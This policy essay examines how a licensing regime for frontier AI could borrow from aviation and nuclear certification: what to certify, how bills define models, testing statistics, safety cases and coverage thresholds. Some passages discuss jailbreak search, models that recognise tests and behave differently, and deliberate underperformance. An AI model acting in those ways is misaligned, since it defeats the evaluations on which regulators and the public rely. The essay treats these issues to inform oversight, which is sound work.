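The manufacturer must also check that the test aircraft's materials, parts and assembly match the type design, and it may not change the aircraft without authorization between that check and the FAA's own test. Even a used aircraft must match an approved design to get a standard airworthiness certificate. This kind of check is easy for model weights, because a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether two copies are identical. A regulator could check prompts and filter settings the same way, but only with a record of them and access to the servers.

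In nuclear power, a vendor that wants a standard reactor design certified writes a design control document, and the NRC makes it binding by referring to it in the regulation that certifies the design. The document for the AP1000 reactor has two main tiers. The first contains the basic design and the acceptance criteria, which a power company cannot change without the NRC's permission. The second contains supporting detail, much of which the company can change without permission after checking the change against criteria in the regulation.

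The final safety analysis report then describes the actual plant. It adopts the design control document and adds what the vendor could not know, such as the flood and earthquake hazards at the site. The company must update the report as it alters the plant, so that inspectors have a current description.

### Five things an AI certificate could cover

AI law has no settled counterpart to the type design. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from academic papers, laws and technical standards. They found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model". They propose that a model consists only of its trained numbers and its architecture, meaning the computations that use those numbers. A system is one or more models plus an interface, the configuration and any other components. Filters, prompts and databases are therefore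 part of the system, though a trained filter may itself be a model. An adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers added to a finished model, is part of the model.

Suppose a developer has a chat model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a filter on the developer's servers reliably blocks such answers. Then a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data) or connects it to tools that can order laboratory supplies, or the developer publishes the weights.

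A certificate for the weights alone would cover one file of numbers and the architecture that runs it. It would be precise but short-lived, because any further training would void it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update weights almost weekly, sometimes just to fix the equivalent of a software bug, and that researchers are working on models whose weights would change constantly. The model in the example would probably fail, because it gives the dangerous answers without its filter. A different model might pass and then become dangerous when somebody gave it tools, and its certificate would still be valid because the weights had not changed. Sun and colleagues point out that a model can pass rigorous safety assessments and still misbehave as part of a larger system.

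If the certificate covers the weights together with the prompt, filters and tools, the example model can pass because of its filter. Developers' own documents have been moving toward describing this whole system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has published "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Loosening the filter or adding a tool would void the certificate, as it should, but so would rewording one line of the prompt, unless the law allowed for small changes. Certifying the system would still not address misuse that no single conversation reveals. A patient user can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions over weeks and several accounts, and a filter that judges each answer separately may let them all through.

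The hosted service includes the developer's software and its staff and routines for watching for misuse, suspending accounts and deciding which customers get which features. A certificate for the service would resemble a reactor's operating license. It would lapse if the developer stopped monitoring, or moved the model to another company's servers without the same controls. But it would offer no protection against a thief who copied the weights, because the copy would run without the developer's monitoring and controls. It also wouldn't cover use inside the lab unless the law included such use.

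One customer's product is the easiest object to judge because it has a stated purpose. Some failures also start in the product. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene materials. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the app's developers rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the app had elicited the output. A product certificate would cover those components, but it would lapse when the customer changed them or the supplier updated the underlying model.

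Aviation has a similar layer. A firm that makes a major change to someone else's aircraft design needs a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original certificate plus the FAA's approval of the change. An AI regulator, however, could face thousands of products. A company seeking approval for a tax assistant would also have little reason to check whether the model inside it could help with a bioweapon.

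Finally, the regulator could certify the training process. It would approve the developer's data sources, methods and checks, and accept the resulting models. There is some precedent in British aviation, where the Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.31 Type design* includes methods of manufacture and assembly in its definition of type design. The certificate would remain valid through weekly updates but lapse when the developer introduced a new kind of data or a new training method. However, an inspector can check a finished aircraft against its design drawings, and training has no equivalent of those drawings. *Certified Safe* warns that models can gain new abilities unpredictably, so a developer could follow an approved process exactly and still produce a dangerous model.

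This is how the three changes in the example would affect each certificate, supposing that the model had obtained it:

| Certified object | Customer fine-tunes the model | Customer connects tools | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Void | Valid, though the model can now do more | Valid, though the filter is gone |
| Weights, prompt, filters and tools | Void | Void, unless the tools were on the approved list | Void for any copy that runs without the filter |
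| Hosted service | Valid only if the approved service includes fine-tuning | Valid only if the approved service allows such tools | Valid for the service; the copies are outside it |
| One customer's product | Void for that product | Void for that product | Valid for that product; the copies are outside it |
| Training process | Valid; the customer's training is outside it | Valid | Valid |

For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the whole system seems to be the best thing to certify, with monitoring and the security of the weights as conditions of the certificate. A data sheet could list the hash of the weights, the filters, the approved tools and the kinds of access that customers may have. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar scheme, in which a regulator would issue a "deployment card" with the conditions for legal deployment and instructions for continued safety. A drafter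 could also borrow the nuclear tiers, so that a developer could reword the prompt without permission but would need permission to loosen a filter.

Open weights are harder to certify because the people who download them receive only one component of the system that the regulator examined. Ball points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, frequently with very little computing power, and that developers of open models often cannot monitor their use. An approval that gave credit for the filter would therefore rely on a safeguard that recipients can remove. For an open release, the certificate should cover the weights together with the changes that a competent outsider could make with modest resources. This is a tougher examination than a hosted model would face, but the case for it does not depend on hostility to open models. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits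 of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but accepts that this could change.

### A product with no list of uses

Aircraft certificates depend on a stated purpose. Before approving an airliner, the FAA must find that no feature makes it unsafe for the category in which the manufacturer wants it certified. For aircraft in the restricted category, the rules also list the permitted jobs, including crop spraying, fish spotting, cloud seeding and towing banners. The FAA can drop requirements that do not suit the job, and it judges safety under the limits set for that use.

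A general-purpose model has no such list. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, defines a foundation model partly as one "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. To find such a model safe for its intended use, a regulator would have to consider nearly everything people do with a computer. Limits are also harder to write. An aircraft's limits are mostly measurable quantities such as speed and weight, and engineers who test near the edges learn a good deal about the points in between. Testers learn much less about how a model will respond to a new prompt, even after trying ten thousand others.

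One reply is that the regulator can ask about a few named dangers, as Anthropic proposes with its four risk areas, rather than whether a model is safe in general. It would then assess whether the developer's models "as deployed", safeguards included, pose a significant risk of catastrophe in any of those areas. That question is still difficult to answer, but it is definite. The FAA's certificates are limited too, since they do not guarantee that an airliner is comfortable or worth the money. This seems a good enough answer to the general-purpose objection.

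The four areas leave out many harms. *Certified Safe* lists fake pornographic images of real people and covert racial stereotypes among the harms that models already cause, and neither fits any of the four areas. A wrong dose from a medical chatbot doesn't fit either. Other laws can deal with some of these harms. Anthropic says that complying with its framework should not make a developer immune from liability, and Ball's scheme shields developers from some lawsuits but does not affect civil rights and consumer protection law. The document should still name the dangers it covers, because the public will otherwise take "certified" to mean safe.

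The more serious gap is dangers that nobody has listed yet. Anthropic expects the list to change, but a model that passed before a change would have been tested only against the old list. The regulator therefore needs the power to reopen certificates when it adds a danger, much as the FAA required manufacturers in 2001 to re-examine the fuel tanks of aircraft it had already certified.

### How the bills define "model" and "deploy"

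S. 2938, a bill pending in the U.S. Congress, does not clearly separate weights, system and service. It defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool" and covers those trained with more than a set amount of computation. A chatbot app is a program, but its filters are not trained on that scale, so it is unclear whether the Department of Energy would test them too. The department could still see the filters, because developers would have to hand over the "interface engine or other implementation" on request. The bill also does not say how much change makes a modification substantial, so a company that fine-tuned an open model for its customers could not be sure whether it had to join the testing program.

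The July text of the FRONTIER Act is more carefully drafted. It defines a frontier model as a trained object and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward the computation threshold. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both hosted access and published weights. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing weights, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature. A developer that had reviewed a model for hosted access would therefore need to assess the risk again if it later published the weights. A customer who connected its own tools to the model would not trigger any requirement.

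The drafting needs work, though. The definition of a frontier model also uses the phrase "substantial modification" for further training, which is not a change in how a model is deployed. The definition of "substantial modification" is also nearly circular, because a change counts if it makes a risk assessment necessary, but a developer would consult the definition to find out whether one was necessary. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations setting out criteria, which would in practice be the definition.

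Anthropic's trigger is easier to apply. A developer would publish a new system card if it deployed a model for general access that was materially more capable in one of the four areas than any it had deployed before. It would also publish one if it deployed a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. Publishing the weights of a filtered model would nearly always meet the second condition.

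The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and of high-risk systems. Sun and colleagues report that, under the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when further components are added, such as a user interface. But neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines clearly define a model, so a company that modifies a model may not know whether it has become the provider of a new one. Another weakness, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), is that the Act's special rules for the most powerful AI apply to models, while systems and agents may be taking over as significant sources of risk. The EU's code of practice addresses this gap partly by listing filters and staged access among the ways a provider can reduce a model's risks.

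### When a changed design becomes a new type

The first step in the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) is to identify the exact configuration the applicant wants to change. The FAA then needs to know how big the change is. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. A manufacturer can approve minor changes by an accepted method before sending the FAA any data.

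All other design changes are major, and the applicant must show that the changed and affected parts comply with the rules. If a major change is also significant, those parts must generally meet current standards rather than those used for the original approval, unless that would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions used for certification. The applicant needs a new type certificate only if the redesign is so extensive that nearly the whole investigation must be repeated.

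The rule about assumptions suits AI best. The model in the example was approved on the assumption that a filter stood between it and the user. That assumption no longer holds once the weights are published, so the release should need fresh approval even though the weights are unchanged. The amount of further training is a poor guide to how much a change matters, because a little can remove a model's safeguards.

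Sun and colleagues describe two proposals for sorting changes to AI models. Hacker and Holweg sort them by type, treating new system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues would sort them by how much the model's behavior changes. Sun and colleagues object that neither proposal starts by defining what the model is, which is the FAA's first step. Once a regulator has defined the model, behavior seems the better measure, though it requires new tests after each change. A rule that presumes that prompts are harmless would poorly fit cases like AlienChat, where the court traced the output to components outside the model.

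Small changes also add up. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) responded to a trend toward fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. The agency now considers all relevant earlier changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. Even so, the 737 MAX entered service under an amendment to a 1967 type certificate. An AI model updated nearly every week could drift far from the approved version within a year. A licensing law should therefore make developers compare each update with the last version the regulator examined in full, because the changes from one week to the next will almost always look minor.

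## Writing the standard a model must meet

Once a law has fixed which version of a model the regulator examines, it has to state what that version must achieve or leave that to the regulator. For airliners, Congress told the FAA to set minimum standards, and the FAA wrote Part 25, which has hundreds of sections on subjects from wing strength to aisle width. An AI law can delegate in the same way, but the regulator would probably know less about how models fail than the FAA's engineers knew about how wings break.

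### What an inspector holds an aircraft against

Some rules in Part 25 are prescriptive, meaning they dictate a feature of the design. For example, neighboring passenger exits on the same side of a deck may be no more than 60 feet apart, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Other rules are performance rules, which set a result and leave the method to the manufacturer. One requires that, on all but small airliners, a full load of passengers and crew be able to get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, through no more than half of the exits. Prescriptive rules are easy to enforce but depend on the rule-writer knowing what a good design looks like. Performance rules leave room for new designs, but they work only if someone can measure the result.

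The best-known performance rule is section 25.1309, on aircraft systems. Any failure that would be catastrophic, roughly one that would destroy the aircraft or kill most of the people aboard, must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may cause it. In its guidance, the FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived the figure from accident history. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The standard therefore depends on a list of the ways the aircraft can fail.

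Engineers calculate how often an aircraft's systems will fail from the known failure rates of their parts, because flying a prototype for a billion hours is impractical. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method fails if one event can disable both systems, or if someone misjudges how serious a failure would be. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's nose-down software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. Under that rating, a design that relied on a single sensor could pass.

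Software does not wear out, and an error in it is present in every copy, so it has no failure rate of this kind. The FAA instead accepts compliance with DO-178C, a software standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. DO-178C assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst its failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, Level D software 26 and Level E software none. At Level A, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and their tests must show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome. Meeting these objectives does not establish a probability of failure. Aviation regulators already accept evidence of careful work where they cannot measure the result, but that work is on code that engineers wrote line by line for a stated purpose.

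### What an inspector holds a reactor against

The NRC's General Design Criteria, 55 short rules in an appendix to Part 50, are mostly performance rules for water-cooled reactors. The first requires a quality assurance program. Another requires a core whose physics tends to counteract a sudden rise in power, and another requires two independent systems, built on different principles, for controlling the nuclear reaction. More detailed regulations set numerical limits. For example, the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel may not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after a loss of coolant.

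NRC staff also look at core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that an accident will badly damage the fuel. Their benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. For new designs they add a benchmark of one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. Both benchmarks are goals that inform the staff's judgment, and a design that misses one does not automatically fail. To estimate the frequency, analysts start from events such as a broken pipe, follow each branch (the pump starts or it doesn't, the operator notices or doesn't) and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in damage. Westinghouse estimated a frequency of about five in 10 million per year for the AP1000.

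Experience gives some reason to distrust such small numbers. By 2011 the world's nuclear plants had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and at least five large power reactors had melted down, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because these were older designs and the NRC had licensed only one of them. But at Fukushima one flood knocked out backup generators that were meant to cover for one another, and an analyst who assumes backups fail independently will miss this kind of event.

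### Why AI has no equivalent

An aircraft engineer can calculate how far a wing will bend before anyone builds it, then check the calculation by loading a real wing until it breaks. AI developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add computation, but they have no accepted theory for predicting which abilities or habits a training run will produce. *Certified Safe* proposes a partial workaround in which a developer would estimate the model's abilities before training and measure them at checkpoints along the way. Large errors in these estimates would show the regulator that the developer did not understand what it was building, but they would not reveal what the finished model will do.

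Regulators also lack a complete list of the ways an AI model can fail. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug, using as the solvent a poison found in antifreeze. The product passed the company's tests, which covered flavor, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity. The company shipped 633 crates, mostly to treat children with strep throat, and more than a hundred people died. Drug regulators have since built a long list of things to test for, often after disasters, and AI regulators are near the start of theirs.

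Methods for measuring even the dangers already on the list are immature. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a regulatory proposal that OpenAI published in June, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Khan found no accepted way to measure the last two and no agreed evaluation methods for the first two. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. The proposal also attaches duties to "severe risk" without defining the term, so a regulator that refused a model on that basis could not expect to win in court.

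### What clean tests can prove

Testing can still put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. If a model fails on an unknown fraction *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a tester sees no failures, the largest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

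For one failure in a billion flight hours, *n* would have to be 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years without a catastrophic failure to show that rate by testing alone, so aviation relies on calculation and on process standards such as DO-178C.

AI tests are much faster than flights, but models also get much more use. The table assumes a model that people use a billion times a day.

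| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day that the tests leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The limit also depends on what the testers sampled. If all 3,000 trials were serious requests for help with a weapon, it applies only to such requests. If a model received 10,000 of them a day, the tests would not rule out up to ten successes a day. That would be a very good record for wrong recipes but a terrible one for a pandemic virus. A standard should therefore set a separate limit for each danger and state which population of requests it covers.

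A developer who finds a failure will fix it and run the tests again. If the second run uses the same 3,000 prompts, a clean result proves little, because the developer has just trained the model on its failures. The regulator needs prompts that the developer has not seen, and it needs to know how many rounds of testing came before the clean one.

### Attackers, and models that recognize tests

The 3/*n* limit holds only if use resembles the test, and attackers deliberately use the model differently. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 3,000 random phrasings has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker whose software tries a million has a 63% chance of breaking through, and can then post the successful phrasing online, where it may work for everyone. The failure rate among people who copy it could be close to 100%, even though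 the tester calculated the limit correctly.

S. 2938's use of expert attackers is a sensible response, but it produces a different kind of result from a random sample. It shows how much skill and time a break-in took, and regulators could write the standard in those terms. Security laboratories already rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with power tools, without claiming that any safe is unbreakable. An AI standard could require, for example, that a team with stated expertise and access fail to get useful weapons help within a stated number of hours. The rating would need regular renewal as attackers improved.

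Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported on preliminary testing by Apollo Research, an outside group. Apollo found no flagrant misbehavior. But the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

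A model that recognizes a test may behave worse outside it. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this, because they measure only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut pollution until it was over. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which is a form of "scheming behavior" under S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill.

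Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, replay tasks from ordinary use, or look inside the model for signs that it is treating the task as a test. A standard should make developers report how often these signs appeared, and the regulator should give little weight to tests in which they were frequent. DO-178C, the standard for flight software, has no such rule because that software cannot detect a test.

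### Capability thresholds

One way around these problems is to base the standard on what a model can do rather than how often it misbehaves. If a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, it does not matter whether its filter catches 99% of requests. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory or release becomes illegal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls the reasoning behind it an "inability argument", meaning that a model below certain red lines could not cause a catastrophe however it behaved.

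One good demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but it is harder to prove that a model lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it poorly. Users also get better at drawing abilities out of a model after release. In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues therefore add a safety margin for a year of improvement in prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. If a model outgrew that margin, its developer would have to make the argument again.

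The inability argument works only until models become capable enough to be dangerous, which is when a licensing law matters most. After that, the developer has to show that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems with much more dangerous abilities.

### Safety cases

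A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues break it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer has to explain why its test results are enough, not just submit them or list the good practices it followed. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

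Industries such as energy and petrochemicals turned to safety cases after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued that companies had been following design rules without thinking hard about whether their plants were safe. AI has hardly any design rules, but safety cases still suit its regulators because they do not require a regulator to know the right design in advance.

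In an example for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. That is a thousand times lower than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, though core damage often kills nobody. By the 3/*n* rule, showing from operating experience that a model's risk is below this threshold would take 30 million years without such an event, so a developer can only support the figure by argument. If a careful reviewer thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the argument contains a serious mistake, that chance is 100,000 times larger than the risk the argument is meant to establish. For now, a regulator would do better to ask for specific claims that testers can attack, such as "this filter stops these people from getting this information", than for a tiny overall probability.

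Critics of safety cases think they give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. A developer also has an incentive to make its case more persuasive by leaving out evidence that would weaken it. I expect the method to work only when a skeptical reviewer can demand more evidence, run tests and reject the case.

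### Developers' own frameworks

State laws such as California's require large developers to publish a safety framework, which is the company's own plan for handling severe risks, so the company writes the standard it must meet. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must justify the framework as well as show that the developer complied with it. Khan makes a similar complaint about the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal, which would test whether a company followed its own framework, so a company could pass an audit by promising little.

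The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a plausible fix in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026. Each developer would still write its own framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for its contents. The framework would have to cover five areas, including cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, and which results would require it to act. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough, a judgment only the government could make.

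ARI would also let the minimum rise but never fall. Technical requirements could still loosen as safety science improved, provided the public's margin of safety did not shrink. The rule would stop companies from weakening their commitments under competitive pressure, but it assumes that somebody can measure the margin. Early AI standards will contain mistakes, and a regulator that finds a test useless must be able to drop it without first proving that the margin is unchanged.

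### Formal verification

A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification on every permitted input, not just on a sample. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks, each with 300 units, for a drone collision-avoidance system. One such property was that a network never reports "clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing, within set ranges of speed and distance. Frontier models are vastly larger, but the greater obstacle is that nobody can write "gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon" as a formula to prove.

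The software around a model is better suited to proof than the model itself. Engineers can specify precisely which accounts may reach the weights, or which network connections a test environment allows, and a regulator could require proof that the software enforces these limits. The regulator could also write prescriptive rules, for example on access logs and encryption, because security engineers know much more about protecting a file than anyone knows about the behavior of the model inside it.

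### Special conditions and the Boeing 787's batteries

When a novel design feature makes the existing aviation standards inadequate, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft under section 21.16 of Part 21. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules, and they are equally binding on the manufacturer.

Boeing's 787 needed special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries because the rules in Part 25 had been written for older battery chemistries. In 2007 the FAA issued nine requirements, including one that the design prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. One test involved driving a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke but there was no fire, and Boeing concluded that a short circuit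 inside one cell would not spread to the others.

In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another gave off smoke in flight over Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the estimate. The FAA grounded the American 787s, and they returned to service that spring with better insulation between battery cells and a steel battery enclosure that vented outside. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Boston fire on an internal short circuit that had spread from cell to cell. It faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit and the FAA for not catching the omission.

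The special condition for the 787's battery was well written, since it prohibited almost exactly what happened. The mistake was accepting weak evidence that the battery met it. An AI law could use the same tool to add requirements for a model with an unusual feature, such as one that keeps learning after release. But special conditions work as exceptions to a large body of settled rules, and those rules set the level of safety the conditions must match. An AI regulator would have no such baseline, so nearly every requirement it wrote would be a special condition. After the 787 inquiry, the safety board advised the FAA to bring in independent experts when it certifies new technology, and that advice would apply to almost every frontier model.

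### The standards in the bills

The federal government already blocks some model releases without a public standard. ARI's August blueprint describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". That month, the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) announced that five Democratic senators, including Schiff, had asked the administration to explain its opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk. In September, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged Senate leaders to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

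S. 2938 leaves the standards for later, and the data meant to inform them would be hard to use. The Energy Department would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines very broadly. One kind of incident is a loss-of-control scenario, which includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that ignored a request for a short answer would qualify. Another is a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, which no test of a single model before release could detect. The department would have to narrow these terms for its failure rates to be useful.

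The SAFE AI Act is the clearest of the current bills on who writes the standard (the government), but it leaves the contents to the regulator. Developers would also need safety frameworks, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. In November, the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

MONITOR is harder to judge, because Hashim and colleagues do not describe what a model would have to show to win approval. Anyone who wants to copy the bill should look first for the finding the agency must make before approving a model. If the agency must find only that the model is "safe", the agency or the verifiers will end up writing the real standard.

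The November version of the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, although the bill began with a plan for one. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, included a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explained that CAISI would decide what was acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarized by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, with some redactions. A developer could meet this duty to disclose even if its report contained bad news.

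| Bill | What a model or developer must meet | Who writes the standard |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Participation in testing; no required result | The Energy Department recommends standards; Congress decides |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding federal safety standards | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on the finding required for approval |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The developer's own framework, plus a published report on each model | Mostly the developer; the government judges verifiers' methods |
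| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | No binding federal safety standard | No federal standard-writer |

Letting an agency write the details is reasonable, but it can take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. An agency must also normally give public notice, take comments and explain its reasoning each time it issues or revises a binding rule. If a licensing law takes effect before its standard exists, the agency must either refuse every model or invent grounds for approval case by case. Under a blocking law, officials would have no standard to cite when they tried to stop a model. Congress should therefore put an interim standard in the statute. It should name the dangers, require a safety case for each, require tests by people who do not work for the developer, and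 oblige the agency to refuse approval when the evidence is too weak to judge.

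## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A licensing law also has to state which models and companies it covers, because safety cases and outside testers would be wasted on a model that sorts email. Aviation and nuclear power have tiers of rules that get stricter as the possible harm grows.

### From ultralights to airliners

An ultralight is a one-seat aircraft for recreation. Under Part 103 of Title 14, a powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, hold no more than five gallons of fuel and fly no faster than 55 knots in level flight. A person can fly one without an airworthiness certificate or a pilot certificate. The pilot may not fly over towns or crowds, so the pilot, who chose to fly, is the person most likely to die in a crash.

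An aircraft's weight and speed indicate how much harm it could do because they determine its kinetic energy in a crash. An ultralight and its pilot weigh perhaps 500 pounds together. A fully loaded Boeing 737-800 weighs about 174,000 pounds and cruises at about 450 knots. Kinetic energy rises with weight and with the square of speed, so the airliner carries more than 20,000 times as much, not counting the energy in its fuel.

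Light-sport aircraft need an airworthiness certificate but no type certificate, because the manufacturer declares that the design meets standards that industry committees wrote and the FAA accepted. They used to be limited to 1,320 pounds and two seats. A 2025 FAA rule drops the weight limit, allows up to four seats and limits the aircraft mainly by stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wing can hold the airplane up. Stall speed largely determines how fast an airplane hits the ground in a forced landing, so it indicates the danger to the occupants better than weight does.

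Part 23 covers the category above them, small airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum weight of 19,000 pounds, which do need type certificates. It divides them into four levels by number of passengers. FAA guidance has accepted a catastrophic system failure once per million flight hours in the simplest single-engine airplanes, a thousand times the rate it accepts in airliners.

Aviation rules also depend on how an aircraft is used. The owner of a business jet can take friends along under Part 91, the general flying rules, without an air carrier certificate. Selling charter flights in the same jet requires a certificate and compliance with Part 135, and scheduled jet service falls under Part 121, the strictest set. The rules are stricter for paid flights because paying passengers cannot judge the pilot or the maintenance, and an airline exposes far more of them to the risk, even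 though payment does not make the jet itself more dangerous.

### From research reactors to power plants

Nuclear regulators traditionally measure a reactor's size by its thermal power, the rate at which it produces heat. The research reactors that the NRC licenses, mostly at universities, range from about 5 watts to 20 megawatts, while an AP1000 power reactor produces about 3,400 megawatts. The Atomic Energy Act tells the NRC to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors as safety and security require.

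Thermal power is a good measure because the more power a reactor produces, the more short-lived radioactive material builds up in its fuel. That material keeps giving off heat after shutdown, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. For an AP1000 that is more than 200 megawatts, enough to melt the core if cooling fails. For a 1-megawatt research reactor it is about 65 kilowatts, which a pool of water can absorb.

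The NRC's newer rules rely less on reactor power and more on calculated harm. Large plants have an emergency planning zone that reaches about ten miles. A 2023 rule lets small modular reactors and other new designs instead use a zone that covers only the area where people could receive more than 1 rem of radiation over four days. For some designs, that area may end at the site boundary. Part 53 likewise ties many requirements to an analysis of the plant's risks, and the proposed Part 57 is meant for microreactors and other reactors of comparable risk. Regulators in both fields have replaced an old measure when they found one that tracked the danger more closely.

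### The AI thresholds

Most AI proposals use training compute to determine which models are covered. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The two common thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Many proposals also include a test of the company's revenue or spending.

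| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company test | Main duties | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10²³, under Commission guidelines | None | Technical documentation, copyright policy | Commission can revise its guidelines |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Commission can amend it |
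| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | All the framework's duties | Agency reviews it at least yearly |
| California SB 53, frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | None | Transparency and incident reports | New legislation |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Also a published safety framework | New legislation |
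| S. 2938, September 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | None | Federal testing program | Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must approve |
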